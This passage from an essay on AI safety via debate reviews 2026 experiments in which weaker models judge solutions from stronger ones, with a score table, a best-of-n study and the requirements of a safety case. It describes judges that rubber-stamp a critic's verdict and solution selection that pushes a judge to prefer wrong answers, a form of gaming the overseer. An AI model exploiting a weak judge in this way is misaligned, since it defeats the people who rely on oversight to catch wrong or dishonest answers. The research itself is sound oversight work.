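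Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, judges rejected wrong answers much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often. The models had not been trained to debate, and the judges may have been better prepared to answer questions than to assess arguments.

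Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal repeated the comparison with 2026 models in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. One model writes a solution to a problem in programming, logic or mathematics. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and the two may then exchange rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is right. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

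| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | Plus author's explanations | Plus critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
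| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy, in which the solution's author keeps explaining it, in five of the eight rows. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well reading only the solution as it did with debate. The author's explanations had misled the judge, and debate only avoided this. In the other four, the judge also did better with debate than with the solution alone, by about 0.05 to 0.19.

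This is better evidence for debate across a reasoning gap than anyone had in 2018. It also fits the original paper's suggestion that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability. The weakest judges summarized the arguments without checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. People may do better than weak models here, as they did in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues.

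The results offer less support for the idea that a judge learns the truth by following a contest. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. The judges also seemed to rely heavily on the critic's verdict. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. This is partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly rubber-stamping the critic's verdict.

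A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that this isn't really debate, because the critic is free to agree. The team accepted that the game isn't adversarial. Their critic had no reward for attacking a correct solution, so the experiment can't show how the judge would cope with an opponent rewarded for doing so.

### What happens when the solver tries harder to win

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied that pressure in 2026 without training any models. For each of 28 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. The researchers could then imitate a stronger solver or critic by choosing the solutions or critiques with the best scores. They measured how often the chosen solution was correct, since that matters most to someone who will use it.

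On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the answers worse, because the judge increasingly preferred wrong solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. Rebuttals helped further on programming and visual puzzles, but made results worse on formal mathematical proofs. Giving the solver more room to think didn't explain the gains on programming and visual puzzles, though it worked better than debate on the proofs.

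So a critic can protect a judge on problems where nothing is hidden, as an opponent protected the frozen judge in the 2026 pixel rerun. But choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. The 2018 proposal relies on both sides improving through competition, and this experiment showed no clear benefit from improving the critic. It couldn't rule out a small one, since there were few problems and the estimates grew noisier as the critic got stronger.

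The critics had a handicap too, because the researchers saved money by not letting them think before writing. A critic would often announce several flaws, retract them, and only then find a real one. By then the judge had little reason to believe it.

### What a safety case would still need

The 2025 safety case sketch lists what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The model must have become good at the debate game, and skill at the game must imply that the model is mostly honest. It must also stay honest after release, and its users must be able to tolerate some errors.

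For the second requirement, the sketch relies on new debate rules that are believed to avoid obfuscated arguments, but only if the reasoning is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual steps do not greatly change the answer.

The odd-or-even question fails this condition badly. If the debaters know all 64 bits for certain, they know the answer for certain. If they are 99% sure of each bit, independently, their chance of being right about the total is

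$$\frac{1+0.98^{64}}{2}\approx 64\%.$$

Asking whether most of the bits are ones would usually be much safer than asking whether their total is odd, since a few mistakes seldom change a clear majority. A developer would have to show that the reasoning behind important real-world questions is more like counting a majority than checking for an odd total.

The sketch also assumes that people reward correct answers reliably enough across all the questions they judge. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were 88% accurate, which is encouraging, but they could trust the quotations, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the judges' mistakes.
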